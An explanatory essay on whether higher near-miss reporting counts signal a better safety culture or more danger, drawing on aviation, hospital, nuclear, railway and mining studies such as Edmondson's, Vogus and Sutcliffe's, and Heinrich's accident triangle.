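# Near-miss reporting rates as evidence of safety culture or of hazard

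## What a near-miss count measures

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, through luck or a late correction. Hospitals, airlines, railways, chemical works and nuclear plants ask their staff to report near misses because they are plentiful, while serious accidents are too rare to learn much from. People eventually compare the totals between organisations or from one year to the next. Safety researchers have long disputed how to interpret a high total, which may mean more danger or a greater willingness among staff to speak up. The dispute now extends to artificial intelligence, for which *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) draws lessons from the reporting systems of nine older industries.

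### The basic terms

Suppose the carpet on an office staircase has come loose. The loose carpet is a hazard, something that could cause injury or damage. An employee catches a heel on it, pitches forward and grabs the handrail. This is a near miss, because without the handrail it would probably have been an accident. The loose carpet and the caught heel are both precursors, meaning events or conditions that could contribute to a serious accident. Whether the employee tells the building manager or just walks more carefully the next day depends on the office's safety culture, its shared habits and expectations about danger.

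Specialists define near misses and accident precursors differently. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004), written for a US workshop on accident warning signs, defines a near miss as an almost complete chain of events that one further event would have turned into an accident, which makes it "a particularly severe precursor". *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004), the Academy's summary of the same workshop, counts any conditions, events and sequences that lead up to accidents as precursors, but notes that the US nuclear regulator uses the word only for events above a set level of severity.

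The term "incident" is even looser. Van der Schaaf and Kanse (2004) use it in *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting* to cover accidents, near misses and dangerous situations. Wei and Heim restrict it to events that caused harm or could have, and classify hazards alone as "issues". The loose carpet is an incident under the first definition but not the second, so two offices with identical staircases could report different numbers even if their staff were equally willing to report. Gnoni, Marais and Saleh found no generally agreed definition of near miss or precursor, though they thought the general meaning easy enough to grasp. Wei and Heim found no consensus, as of July 2025, on what counts as an AI incident.

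The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Culture Policy Statement* defines safety culture as the values and behaviours that result when leaders and staff together put safety ahead of competing goals. It lists nine traits of a good safety culture. The trait closest to reporting is freedom to raise concerns without fear of retaliation; others concern leaders' decisions, the planning of work and a questioning attitude. Free reporting therefore provides some evidence about a few of these traits but little about the rest.

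### How an event gets into the record

Some reporting is compulsory. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires pilots, maintenance engineers, air traffic controllers, ground handlers and certain others to report listed kinds of occurrence, including near collisions, fuel problems and structural defects, within 72 hours of learning of them. But ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, warns that a mandatory system may still bring in reports with the bare minimum of information, and that people work hard to avoid having to report if they expect to suffer for it.

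Voluntary systems exist to collect what the compulsory ones miss. The best known is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in the United States, which NASA's *ASRS* traces to a near miss in 1974. A United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport near Washington at night descended too early, narrowly missed a mountain and discovered the mistake only after landing. They reported it to their company's new internal reporting programme, which warned only other United pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made much the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board. Since 1976 any pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member has been able to report to ASRS in confidence. The Federal Aviation Administration pays for the system, but NASA runs it, because the aviation community would not have trusted its own regulator with reports of its mistakes. A pilot who files within ten days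 of an inadvertent violation can usually escape a fine or a suspended licence, which is a strong incentive to file that has little to do with how dangerous the event was.

Automatic detection provides a second way to find the same events, independent of anyone's willingness to report them. Airlines run software over recorded flight data to pick out departures from normal flying, and plants use alarms and fault-detection algorithms in a similar way. Recorded data can also correct what people remember. According to the FAA, even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in clear-air turbulence often differ considerably from the distance on the flight data recorder. However, software finds only what someone has set it to look for, and it rarely shows why a crew acted as it did, so investigators still have to ask the crew.

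### The count as a product

An event has to pass several stages before it adds one to a total. Written out, the expected number of reports in a period is:

reports = amount of activity × events per unit of activity × chance of being noticed × chance of being reported × chance of being classed as countable

Each chance applies only to events that got through the previous stage. The last three multiplied together give the reporting probability, which is the chance that an event that occurred is noticed, reported and kept in the count. If staff notice 80% of events and report half of those, and the safety office keeps half of the reports, the reporting probability is 20%. Underreporting, in the strict sense, covers only the part of the missing 80% that met the definition and should have been recorded.

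Activity is the amount of work in which events could happen, such as the number of flights, hospital admissions or chemical batches. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists 107,879 reports received in 2019, 65,656 in 2020 and 106,087 in 2023. The most obvious explanation for most of the 39% drop in 2020 is that the pandemic reduced the number of flights. Safer flying and a sudden reluctance to report are less plausible explanations.

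Most people hope a near-miss count reflects events per unit of activity, the factor that represents the danger in the work. This factor is a crude measure of danger because it gives every event the same weight. ICAO describes two hypothetical airports, one with frequent but simple hazards and the other with fewer but more serious ones. The first has the higher number but may well be safer.

Whether anyone notices a near miss depends on attention, instruments and sometimes luck. The United crew learned how close they had come only after landing. If they had never worked it out, their flight would have counted as uneventful.

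The chance that a person reports what they have noticed is the factor most closely tied to safety culture, and when it is low, the usual explanation is fear of punishment. Van der Schaaf and Kanse studied why operators at a Dutch chemical plant hardly ever reported their own mistakes after correcting them, even though the plant had a trusted, punishment-free reporting system. The plant had about 200 employees and received some two reports a day. For 15 working days, 21 operators on one shift kept confidential diaries of the mistakes they had made and corrected. They recorded 33, and said of only three that they would also have gone into the normal system.

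The operators wrote that the event held no lesson, that the system was not meant for that sort of thing, or that the mistake was fixed and had left no consequences. None mentioned fear or shame. Yet on average they judged that the events could have turned out as badly as those the plant normally recorded. The study is small and covers one kind of event, and the operators were describing what they would have done. But it shows that staff can trust a reporting system and still not report most near misses of one kind.

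Finally, a near-miss count depends on the rules for what to include. According to the FAA's *Business Rules* for the ASRS data, less than 20% of submitted reports enter the database, and NASA's analysts merge several reports of one event into a single record. The number of records is therefore much lower than the number of reports submitted. As the National Academy of Engineering's summary explains, a high threshold for what counts can exclude serious events that nobody anticipated, while a low one can overwhelm analysts with false alarms.

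The threshold for what counts as a near miss also drifts. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, cameras had recorded foam breaking off the fuel tank and striking the craft on 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures. Engineers and managers had come to see this as inevitable, and either unlikely to endanger the shuttle or an acceptable risk. A vague threshold is also easier to evade. Wei and Heim describe how US carmakers, under unclear rules on safety defects, denied that faults were safety-related, in one case before recalling vehicles for the same faults.

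### One number, two unknowns

A hypothetical plant has 100 near misses a year and records 20% of them, so its count is 20. The next year its count is 42. The table gives three possible explanations for a rise of about that size.

| What changed | Events | Reporting probability | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Culture improves, and the plant becomes safer | 70 | 60% | 42 |
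| Danger grows, and reporting stays as it was | 210 | 20% | 42 |
| The safety office stops discarding half of the reports | 100 | 40% | 40 |

The plant has 30% fewer near misses than before in the first of these histories and more than twice as many in the second. A manager who sees only the count of 42 cannot tell these two histories apart. The third could occur without any change in danger or candour.

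Chance does not explain the rise. If events are independent, a plant that expects 20 reports will often get between 15 and 25, but hardly ever 42. Something has changed, but the count alone is not enough to tell what.

If N is the number of events and p is the probability that an event is reported, then N × p = 42. Every N from 42 upwards has a p that fits, such as 42 events all reported, 84 with half reported, or 420 with a tenth reported. The count rose by a factor of 2.1, which is the change in events multiplied by the change in reporting probability. That rise could reflect an improved culture, with events falling to 0.7 times their earlier number while the reporting probability tripled, or growing danger, with 2.1 times as many events and no change in reporting. If no reports were duplicates or mistaken, the count alone shows only that at least 42 near misses occurred.

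Analysts usually respond by dividing by activity, as English hospitals do when they publish incidents per 100 admissions. This stops a large hospital from looking worse than a small one merely because of its size, but it removes only the first factor. Suppose the plant ran 1,000 batches in each year. Its rate is then 4.2 reports per 100 batches whether the culture improved or the danger grew, because both histories have the same number of reports and batches. The rate is still the product of two unknowns, events per batch and reporting probability. The denominator can also mislead, because a frail patient who stays three weeks offers many more occasions for error than one who goes home the same evening, yet each counts as one admission.

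English hospital data show that a count can rise sharply for reasons other than increased danger. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety*, found 66,931 reports from acute hospitals for 2003 to 2005, when the national reporting system was new, and 1,093,091 for a single year by 2013. The count rose because more hospitals and more staff had started using the system, not because hospitals had become sixteen times as dangerous.

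### Three readings of the same count

Some people see a high count as a sign of a good safety culture, in which people notice trouble and trust their managers with it. ICAO leans towards this view when it suggests that many reports may reflect a sincere commitment to finding hazards early, and the European Commission (2020) listed a larger number of reports among the achievements of the EU's aviation rules. Others see a high count as a warning, because near misses are events that almost became accidents. A third view is that the count mixes too many things to be used to rank organisations. Howell and colleagues reached this conclusion about hospitals, and the EU regulation states that the information exchanged under it should not serve as a benchmark for safety performance.

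Much of the disagreement is about how much reporting probability varies. If it were nearly the same everywhere, counts would track danger fairly well. Hospital figures suggest that it varies widely, though they concern events that did harm patients. *Registration of catheter-related complications in adverse events reporting systems*, a study of six Dutch hospitals, cites a large English hospital where routine reporting caught only 5% of such events, and a Dutch national scheme for surgery that registered 85% of the serious ones. The two systems record different things, so the gap overstates the difference one would find between two similar hospitals. But if the plant's reporting probability could lie anywhere in that range, its 42 reports could represent anywhere from about 50 to 840 near misses.

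The warning view also depends on the common-cause hypothesis, which holds that minor events predict serious accidents because both have the same causes. If stumbles on the stairs and reactor explosions have different causes, even a perfect count of stumbles gives little warning of an explosion. All three camps must also account for the fact that once the count becomes a target, a manager whose bonus depends on it can change the number while conditions at the plant stay the same.

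## The case that more reports show a better safety culture

People who see a high number of reports as a good sign argue that near misses are common everywhere. Every busy ward gives some wrong doses, and every airline has crews who sometimes mishear an instruction. On this view, the number of reports depends mainly on how willing staff are to report these events, so a ward with hardly any reports is more worrying than one with dozens.

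Simple arithmetic shows why a low count of reports looks suspicious. Suppose a ward gives 1,000 doses of medicine a week and about one in 200 goes wrong, which makes about 20 errors in four weeks. If the nurses report half of them, the ward can expect ten reports, and the chance of getting none is about 1 in 22,000. If they report one error in twenty, the ward can expect one report, and the chance of getting none is 37%. Four weeks without a report are therefore strong evidence of poor reporting, provided the ward makes errors at about the usual rate, since a ward that had nearly eliminated its errors could also go four weeks without a report.

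The same reasoning applies when wards are ranked by report count. If danger varies twofold between wards but the probability that a near miss is reported varies tenfold, the ranking mostly reflects differences in reporting. The best-known evidence that real wards differ in this way comes from a study designed to show something else.

### Edmondson's eight hospital units

Amy Edmondson, a Harvard specialist in organisational behaviour, joined a team of medical researchers studying drug errors in hospitals. She expected units with better leadership and working relationships to have fewer errors. She found the opposite and published the result in 1996. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises her paper in detail.

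Edmondson opened the paper with the case of a patient recovering from heart surgery. An evening nurse noticed that the drip bag held lidocaine, a heart rhythm drug, instead of heparin, which prevents blood clots. The patient had arrived more than 24 hours earlier, and at least six professionals had been responsible for the patient's care between the prescription and the discovery. Edmondson thought that failing to notice a mistake mattered as much as making it, and she wanted to know whether some groups were better than others at catching mistakes in time.

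Her eight units were randomly selected from two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts and informally visiting the units every day, and by collecting confidential written reports from staff. They counted errors that injured a patient and errors that could have but did not, so their total included near misses. The rate ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days across the units.

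Edmondson also sent a survey, based on one for cockpit crews, to 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, of whom 159 replied. She compared each unit's average ratings with its error rate by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Units with higher ratings tended to have higher rates of recorded errors. The error rate had a correlation of 0.74 with each of three ratings: the nurse manager's coaching, how well the manager set direction, and the quality of relationships in the unit. Its correlation with how well members thought the unit performed was 0.76.

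When Edmondson adjusted for severity of illness, the association became slightly stronger. This suggests that the better-led units didn't record more errors just because they had sicker patients, who need more drugs and so offer more chances for error. Sicker patients on more drugs would presumably also have had more harmful drug reactions that involved no human error, but those reactions showed no relationship with the ratings. Edmondson concluded that a recorded error rate reflects both the errors people make and their willingness to report them, and that willingness may be the greater influence where errors have serious consequences.

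This explanation came after the original hypothesis had failed, and the survey alone gave it only modest support. The survey's most direct questions correlated less strongly with the error rate than the general ratings of managers did. The correlation was 0.55 for a score of willingness to report and 0.44 for disagreement with the statement that mistakes are held against people. Neither was statistically significant.

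The argument therefore depends on a second researcher, who observed and interviewed staff in each unit without having seen the survey or the error data, and then ranked the eight units by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking matched the error rates closely, with one unit clearly out of place. Because the researcher didn't know which units had high error rates, that knowledge could not have led them to look for openness there. Luck is also a poor explanation for a close match, since eight units can be ranked in 40,320 different orders. A poor match would have seriously weakened Edmondson's new explanation.

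The observer also found that the manager of the most open unit considered a "nonpunitive environment" vital, and that one nurse under the most authoritarian manager felt "on trial" after injuring a patient. According to a later Harvard Magazine profile of Edmondson, managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, while those in the open units often wore scrubs and talked to staff about their own mistakes.

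However, the observer could not tell whether the open units also made more errors. Checking that requires a way to find errors without relying on voluntary reports, which Edmondson's chart reviews partly provided. Errors known only from voluntary reports correlated 0.79 with the manager's coaching, while errors that the chart review also picked up correlated 0.31. One would expect this difference if good managers received more reports but their units did not make more errors. But with only eight units, the difference may be chance. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.31 across eight units is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.8.

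Edmondson wrote that actual errors were "confounded inextricably" with detected ones, and that her data could not directly support the idea that open units make fewer errors. Harvard Magazine later went further, saying that leaders who bring errors to the surface can significantly reduce mistakes in the long run. That may be true, but the 1996 study followed the units for only six months and did not test it.

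### Reporting culture and just culture

The psychologist James Reason developed a theory of why willingness to report varies and how managers can increase it. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, argued that an organisation with no recent accidents can stay wary only by collecting information about errors and near misses, and that this depends on the people in direct contact with the danger. He used the term "reporting culture" for a climate in which they are prepared to report their own mistakes. The obstacles he listed were extra work, doubt that management will act, a natural wish to forget the whole thing and, above all, fear of reprisals. (The operators at the Dutch chemical plant, who kept quiet because they saw no lesson in mistakes they had already fixed, are a reminder that fear is not always the main one.)

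Reason (2000), in *Human error*, held that a reporting culture requires a "just culture", in which everyone understands the line between blameless and blameworthy acts. He did not want a no-blame culture, because he thought that a few unsafe acts, such as sabotage or working under the influence of drugs, deserve punishment and that staff would find a blanket amnesty neither credible nor fair.

To decide whether an error deserves blame, Reason recommended Neil Johnston's substitution test. Suppose a nurse picks up the wrong one of two nearly identical vials. The manager imagines another nurse with similar training and experience in the same situation, knowing only what the first nurse knew. If the second nurse would probably have made the same mistake, blaming the first only hides the problem with the vials. Reason also suggested asking the nurse's colleagues whether they could be sure they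 wouldn't have made the same mistake. His full procedure includes further questions, such as whether the person knowingly broke a safety rule and, if so, whether the rule was workable.

If staff can predict the answers to such questions, they can report an honest slip without much risk. The number of reports then becomes a rough measure of trust, which is why people who hold this view value it. But a reporting culture and a just culture were only two of the four parts of Reason's safety culture. The others were flexibility in a crisis and a willingness to learn from the information and make reforms. A company could collect thousands of reports without making any reforms.

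### Schemes designed to raise the count

Reason used two successful aviation reporting schemes to identify five features that affect the number and quality of reports. Three build trust: protection from discipline as far as practicable, confidentiality, and keeping the people who collect reports separate from those who can punish. The other two, quick and useful feedback and a form that is easy to fill in, motivate people to report.

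NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has all five. Analysts may telephone the person who filed a report to clarify it, and they remove names and other identifying details. They return the strip of the form with the person's name and address as proof of filing, and later destroy the original report. The FAA is not allowed to ask who filed it. For feedback, NASA sends alerts to whoever can fix a fault and publishes a monthly newsletter of anonymous cases. In one case NASA describes, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge and repaint a faded "X" on a stretch of pavement after a report about confusing markings there.

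The protection from punishment has limits, much as Reason's just culture would require. It does not cover crimes, accidents or cases where a pilot turns out to be unqualified or incompetent. It also excludes pilots whom the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. Air traffic controllers have a separate scheme.

The system received about 400 reports a month at the start, and according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), it now generally receives more than 10,000. Trust does not explain all of the growth, because air traffic also grew, and pilots can now file online or have reports passed on electronically from other reporting programmes.

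British Airways is the more interesting case because Reason also had figures for severity. The airline promised its crews that it would not discipline anyone over a reported incident, except in rare cases where someone had taken a risk that no reasonably prudent colleague would have taken. The rate at which crews filed safety reports more than tripled between 1990 and 1995. The number of reports in the two highest risk categories fell by two-thirds between the first half of 1993 and the first half of 1995.

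A rising total with fewer serious events is what we would expect if people were reporting more and flying more safely. It is better evidence than a rising total alone, because growing danger would normally produce more serious events too. However, the airline graded the risk itself, partly by judging how likely an event was to recur, so more lenient grading could explain some of the fall. British Airways also scanned its flight recorders for abnormal events, and that data could have shown whether the fall was real, but Reason did not compare it with the reports.

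More reporting does not always make people safer. Reason described a Swedish workplace study in which staff made more suggestions after a new incident-reporting scheme was introduced, but the accident rate did not fall significantly. In a follow-up, the researchers trained workers to recognise and interpret critical incidents. Injuries then became 56% less severe, though accidents were as frequent as before.

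### The English health service's reading

The English health service officially adopted the view that more reports show a better safety culture. NHS England's *Patient safety incident reporting continues to improve* (2014) presented a 12.8% annual rise in reports to its national system as a sign of greater openness. NHS England's *NaPSIR workbook commentary* (2021) stated as a general rule that a rise in reports reflects a better reporting culture and does not mean the service has become less safe, and that a fall does not mean it has become safer. NHS England's *NaPSIR workbook commentary* (2022) repeated the rule but said only that a rise "generally" reflects a better reporting culture.

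The added word matters because if a rise were always good news about culture and never bad news about safety, nobody could use a count to detect growing danger. NHS England was also describing national totals over time, not differences between hospitals. Howell and colleagues were sceptical that hospitals that report more are safer than those that report less.

Suzette Woodward, director of patient safety at the agency then in charge of the national system, had earlier made a stronger case by looking at severity, as Reason did. Between two successive periods, reports rose 25%, from 379,345 to 473,162, while cases of severe harm fell 34%, from 3,643 to 2,412. In Clinical Services Journal's *Deaths from safety incidents show decrease*, Woodward called this "real evidence" of a better safety culture. Greater danger alone is unlikely to have produced that combination, as long as hospitals judged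 severity by the same standard in both periods.

Officials also treated low counts as suspicious. In an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *NHS*, a minister described open reporting as a pillar of good safety culture and said that the national system encouraged high reporting and that the regulator, the Care Quality Commission, used low reporting in its work.

The health service has since replaced the national system with a new one, Learn from Patient Safety Events. Staff recorded 829,300 events there in the first three months of 2026, according to Patient Safety Learning's *NHS England patient safety event data quarterly publication*. The concepts and definitions have changed, and the health service's *Data principles* warn against comparing the new figures directly with the old ones. NHS England's current guidance, *Safety culture*, states that staff should feel confident of fair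 treatment when something goes wrong and that managers should rarely single out an individual, which is close to Reason's view.

### Nursing units where a better culture went with fewer reports

A much larger study than Edmondson's challenges this view most directly. In *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways*, Vogus and Sutcliffe (2007) surveyed 1,033 nurses in 78 units of ten American Catholic hospitals. They then counted the medication errors each unit reported to its hospital's incident system over the next six months, which averaged 12 per unit.

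They measured culture by asking nurses to rate nine habits, together called "safety organizing", on a seven-point scale. The habits included discussing what to look out for when handing over a patient, and talking about mistakes and how to learn from them. Units that scored higher reported fewer errors, whereas they should have reported more if open discussion mainly leads to more reporting. After allowing for the size and type of the unit, staffing, and nurses' experience and education, each additional point on the scale was associated with about 29% fewer reports (95% confidence interval 8% to 46%). However, most units scored within half a point of one another, so the typical difference was only about one report in six months.

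Vogus and Sutcliffe argued that the lower counts reflected safer care. They reasoned that if many reports were the mark of a good unit, units with many reports should also do well on other measures, but nurse managers rated those units lower for safety. These ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because a manager who keeps receiving incident reports may rate the unit poorly for that reason. Vogus and Sutcliffe also acknowledged that in earlier research, incident systems had captured only 5–15% of medication errors. With so many errors missing from the counts, a modest difference in reporting could produce the whole result.

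In the same regression, each additional point of trust in the nurse manager, on a seven-point scale, went with about 22% more reported errors, a finding much closer to Edmondson's. Nurses who trusted their manager were presumably more willing to report, as in the open units of Edmondson's 1996 study. By the study's coefficients, an extra point of trust went with about 50% more reports in units well below average on safety organizing, but almost no difference in units well above average. One explanation is that trust increases reporting only where there are many errors to report.

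A companion paper helps to separate reporting from events because it also includes patients' falls, which are harder for a nurse to hide than a late dose. In *The Safety Organizing Scale*, Vogus and Sutcliffe (2007) analysed 94 units from the same health system, surveyed in the same months. The percentages below are calculated from their coefficients.

| One more point of | Reported medication errors | Reported falls |
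|---|---|---|
| Safety organizing | 49% fewer | 47% fewer |
| Trust in the manager | 22% more | 6% more (not significant) |
| Commitment to the unit | 15% more (not significant) | 60% more |

Safety organizing was associated with fewer medication errors and fewer falls, as it should be if well-organised units are safer. Trust was associated with more medication errors but had no clear association with falls, as expected if trust mainly affects what people choose to report. The last row does not fit this pattern. There is no obvious reason why units to which nurses feel attached should report more falls, unless committed nurses are more conscientious about filling in the forms. The two papers also share hospitals and a survey period, so they are not independent confirmations.

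### How both results could be true

Edmondson may have measured a different part of culture than Vogus and Sutcliffe did. Her ratings centred on leadership, and her observer ranked openness. Both plausibly make people more likely to report an error. Vogus and Sutcliffe measured safety organizing, which consists largely of habits that prevent errors. An organisation can have a lot of one and little of the other, so safety culture, treated as a single quantity, may have no fixed relationship with the number of reports.

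The two studies also counted different things. For Vogus and Sutcliffe, a medication error meant that a patient did not receive the right drug, in the right dose, at the right time and by the right route. Edmondson's total included errors that had only the potential to harm, and units with higher-rated managers also intercepted more errors. If a nurse corrects a wrong dose before giving it, that near miss can add to a count like Edmondson's but not to one like Vogus and Sutcliffe's, because the patient gets the right dose. A unit that is good at catching mistakes could therefore have a high count in one study and a low count in the other.

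Other research mostly supports the idea that a good safety culture goes with fewer harmful events, though much of it relies on nurses' self-reports. In *Systematic review*, on nurses' attitudes to safety, four of six studies linked better attitudes to fewer medication errors. One of the four, by Hofmann and Mark, covered 81 units in 42 American hospitals. *The association between patient safety culture and adverse events* lists that study's error data as coming from chart review, while *Systematic review* describes them as incident records, which, unlike chart review, depend on staff being willing to report. But Hofmann and Mark also found fewer urinary tract infections in units with a better safety climate, and infections can be counted without anyone admitting a mistake.

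Infection Control Today's *Patient safety improves when leaders walk safety talk* describes a Belgian team's survey of 54 nursing teams in four hospitals. Hannes Leroy and colleagues asked whether head nurses acted on their own words about safety, and asked separately how committed nurses were to working safely and how willing they were to report an error. Teams had fewer errors when the head nurse's words and actions matched, according to McKnight's *Study finds medical error reduction trigger*. However, good leadership does not reliably make nurses more willing to report. *The Influence of Nursing Leadership Styles on Medication Safety* includes a survey of 144 American nurses about "transformational" leadership, which aims to inspire staff. This style directly reduced nurses' willingness to report errors but indirectly increased it by improving feedback and reducing punishment, with no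 significant effect overall.

If a better safety culture both prevents errors and leads staff to report a larger share of them, the number of reports rises only when the second effect is larger. This is more likely where reporting is poor. A hospital whose staff report 10% of errors could nearly double its count by reaching 20%, even if it also prevented a few errors. A hospital whose staff already report 80% can raise its count by at most a quarter through fuller reporting, so its count will fall if the better culture also prevents more than a fifth of its errors.

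## The case that more reports show more danger

People who see a high count as a warning start from the possibility that Edmondson's open hospital units may have made more errors as well as reporting more of them. Suppose each near miss at the hypothetical plant described earlier has a one in 1,000 chance of turning into a disaster. The plant can expect a disaster about every ten years if it has 100 near misses a year, and about every five years if it has 210, however good its reporting culture is.

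When near-miss reports rise, it is also worse to mistake growing danger for better reporting than the reverse, because managers miss the chance to prevent an accident. The opposite mistake wastes money on investigations and may put some staff off reporting. Before the loss of the shuttle Columbia, engineers and managers explained away even foam strikes that cameras had recorded.

All of this assumes that minor events and serious accidents are connected.

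### Heinrich's and Bird's ratios

The best-known argument for a connection between near misses and injuries comes from H. W. Heinrich, who published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931 after 17 years in industry, mainly in insurance. Heinrich wanted companies to investigate every accident, including harmless ones. Wright (2002) traces how the idea developed in a doctoral thesis, *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*. Heinrich estimated from insurance claims that of 330 similar accidents to the same person, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a disabling injury. Safety manuals usually draw these numbers as a triangle with the disabling injury at the tip.

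Frank Bird, of the Insurance Company of North America, later analysed 1,753,498 accident reports from 297 companies and added a level for property damage.

| Outcome | Heinrich | Bird |
|---|---|---|
| Serious or disabling injury | 1 | 1 |
| Minor injury | 29 | 10 |
| Damage to property | no separate figure | 30 |
| No injury or visible damage | 300 | 600 |

Both sets of figures are averages, and the ratio varies greatly between jobs. West German accident records suggested about 70,000 near accidents for every death. Railway maintenance workers, as Wright points out, tend to have either near misses or fatal accidents, presumably because a train that hits someone rarely causes a minor injury.

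A ratio that describes one period may not hold in the next. If it did, a company that halved its no-injury accidents would also halve its disabling injuries. *Heinrich's pyramid and occupational safety* (2018) tested whether the proportions changed when the accident rate fell, using 28 months of data from more than 50,000 Chilean companies. They did change, so strictly speaking the triangle failed the test, although with so many companies even a trivial discrepancy can be statistically significant. The paper considered the discrepancy small enough to call the triangle valid for practical purposes, and recommended minor accidents as a signal of a firm's overall safety. Minor accidents, however, are harder to overlook than near misses.

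### The common-cause hypothesis

The common-cause hypothesis, that minor and serious events share causes, is separate from any claim about their ratio. An office cleaner and a roofer may both slip because the surface is wet and their shoes are worn. The roofer is much more likely to die, so the two jobs have very different ratios of minor to serious events despite the common causes. A factory could also have 300 dropped tools for every electrocution, year after year, even if the two had unrelated causes.

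Railway signals show why the hypothesis is plausible. A driver who passes a red signal may be on a stretch of line where no other train could be in the way, or heading for a busy junction. Wright notes that the driver may have missed the signal for the same reasons in both places, even though only one event could have killed anyone. In *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses*, Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020) state the hypothesis more broadly, as the idea that similar networks of influencing factors contribute to near misses and to harmful outcomes. On the railway, these factors might include the rota and the signal's position as well as the driver's inattention.

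Heinrich's own evidence for shared causes was weak. He reviewed about 50,000 accidents and gave each a single cause, such as faulty instruction or inattention. The mix of causes looked much the same for major injuries, minor injuries and accidents without injury. But Heinrich seems to have assigned all the causes himself, and later editions of the book left this analysis out.

The 1980 edition of Heinrich's book, which Dan Petersen and Nestor Roos revised after his death, argued against the hypothesis that minor and severe injuries have the same causes. Electricity accounted for 13% of deaths and permanent total disabilities but a negligible share of temporary disabilities. Handling materials accounted for 25% of temporary disabilities but only 6% of deaths and permanent total disabilities. Wright objected that these are types of accident, not causes, and that poor training could lead to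 both a strained back and an electric shock. This is a fair defence of the hypothesis, but it makes it less useful to a manager who only has a count, because a rise in strained backs is weak evidence of an electrical hazard unless the two share an underlying cause.

The safety scientist Andrew Hale proposed a narrower version, in which each type of accident has its own triangle. At a Dutch chemical plant, Hale found that almost all injuries that kept people off work came from activities such as walking around the site and using the stairs. The number of these injuries gives little warning of a toxic release, though the number of small leaks might give more. In another study that Wright describes, chemical companies' rates of lost-time injuries had little or no correlation with their rates of leaks and spills.

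Dekker and Pitzer (2015), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, think the evidence for common causes is poor at best. They cite the 2010 blowout at the Macondo oil well, which killed 11 people after six years supposedly without incidents or injuries. Macondo is strong evidence against using injury rates to judge the danger of a blowout, but weaker evidence against Hale's version, in which the relevant near misses would have been earlier losses of control over a well.

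### Weighting events by severity

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission weights each event by the estimated chance that it would have led to damage to the reactor core. Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power and one of its two backup generators fails to start. Analysts take a risk model of the plant, treat these two failures as certain, and keep the usual probabilities for the other failures needed to damage the core. If each generator fails one time in 50, and staff fail to restore power in time on one occasion in 20, the event has a weight of 1 in 1,000. If only the outside power had failed, the weight would have been 1 in 50,000. The regulator counts an event as a precursor if its weight is at least one in a million. Ten events at that minimum add up to 1 in 100,000, a hundredth of the weight of the storm outage with the failed generator.

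These weights are only as accurate as the risk model. The calculation above assumes that the generators fail independently, so it would badly understate the danger if both were in the same basement, where one flood could disable them. But weighting the reports gives the warning view a better measure than the raw count, because extra reports of trivial faults don't make a plant appear much more dangerous.

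Most near-miss schemes have no such model and rely on judgement. The Confidential Incident Reporting and Analysis System (CIRAS), a voluntary scheme for UK railway staff, asked people to rate how badly their incidents could have ended, and they rated a third as potentially fatal. Wright, who helped develop the scheme, suggested that some people exaggerated to be taken seriously, while others imagined everything going wrong at once. The scheme's administrators then tried rating the incidents themselves, but their ratings were unreliable too.

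### Comparing causes on the railways

Wright thought nobody had tested the common-cause hypothesis properly, because most earlier researchers had compared the numbers or types of accidents rather than their causes. The thesis therefore compared the causes of 240 incidents involving train drivers at one UK company. Seventeen led to death or injury, 25 led only to damage, and 198 were near misses.

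Of the near misses, 106 came from voluntary reports to CIRAS and the other 92 from the company's own investigations, mostly of trains that had passed red signals. Equipment on most of the network detects such trains automatically, so drivers have little chance to hide these incidents.

Wright read each report, drew a diagram of how the incident had developed, and chose causes from a list of 21, which included inattention, fatigue, maintenance and broken rules. This gave 750 causes in total. Wright then calculated each item's share of the causes at each level of severity. Only three items differed significantly between levels: training, procedures and "knowledge based" errors, in which someone reasons wrongly about an unfamiliar problem. All three made up a larger share of the causes in incidents that killed or injured someone than in near misses. Wright called this qualified support for the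 hypothesis, and published a paper on the subject with Tjerk van der Schaaf in 2004.

The three differences may not be real. A panel of expert managers investigated deaths and injuries by questioning witnesses and commissioning technical tests, while a missed signal usually led to a brief report by the driver's own manager. The panel was much more likely to discover that the training or the procedures were at fault.

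However, the test could easily have missed real differences, because it included only 17 incidents with death or injury. Wright also used a strict threshold for significance to allow for the number of comparisons. This is normally cautious, but here it favoured the hypothesis, because every difference that fell short of the threshold counted as support. At the usual 5% level, two of the four broad groups of causes would also have differed significantly. Technical causes, for instance, made up about 14% of near-miss causes but only 5% of the causes of deaths and injuries.

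In *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007) ran a similar test on signals passed at danger on Dutch railways, and again found the same patterns of causes in accidents and near misses. That makes the hypothesis more credible for railways. But comparing causes cannot show whether a company with more near misses also has more accidents. The finding therefore supports studying the content of voluntary reports much more strongly than it supports treating a larger number of them as a warning.

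### Near misses and deaths in American mines

Heinrich's original data are no longer available, so nobody can check the 1931 ratio. But Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, used government records of 27,446 US mines between 2000 and 2012 to test whether a mine with more minor events in one year was more likely to have a fatal accident in the next. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a year.

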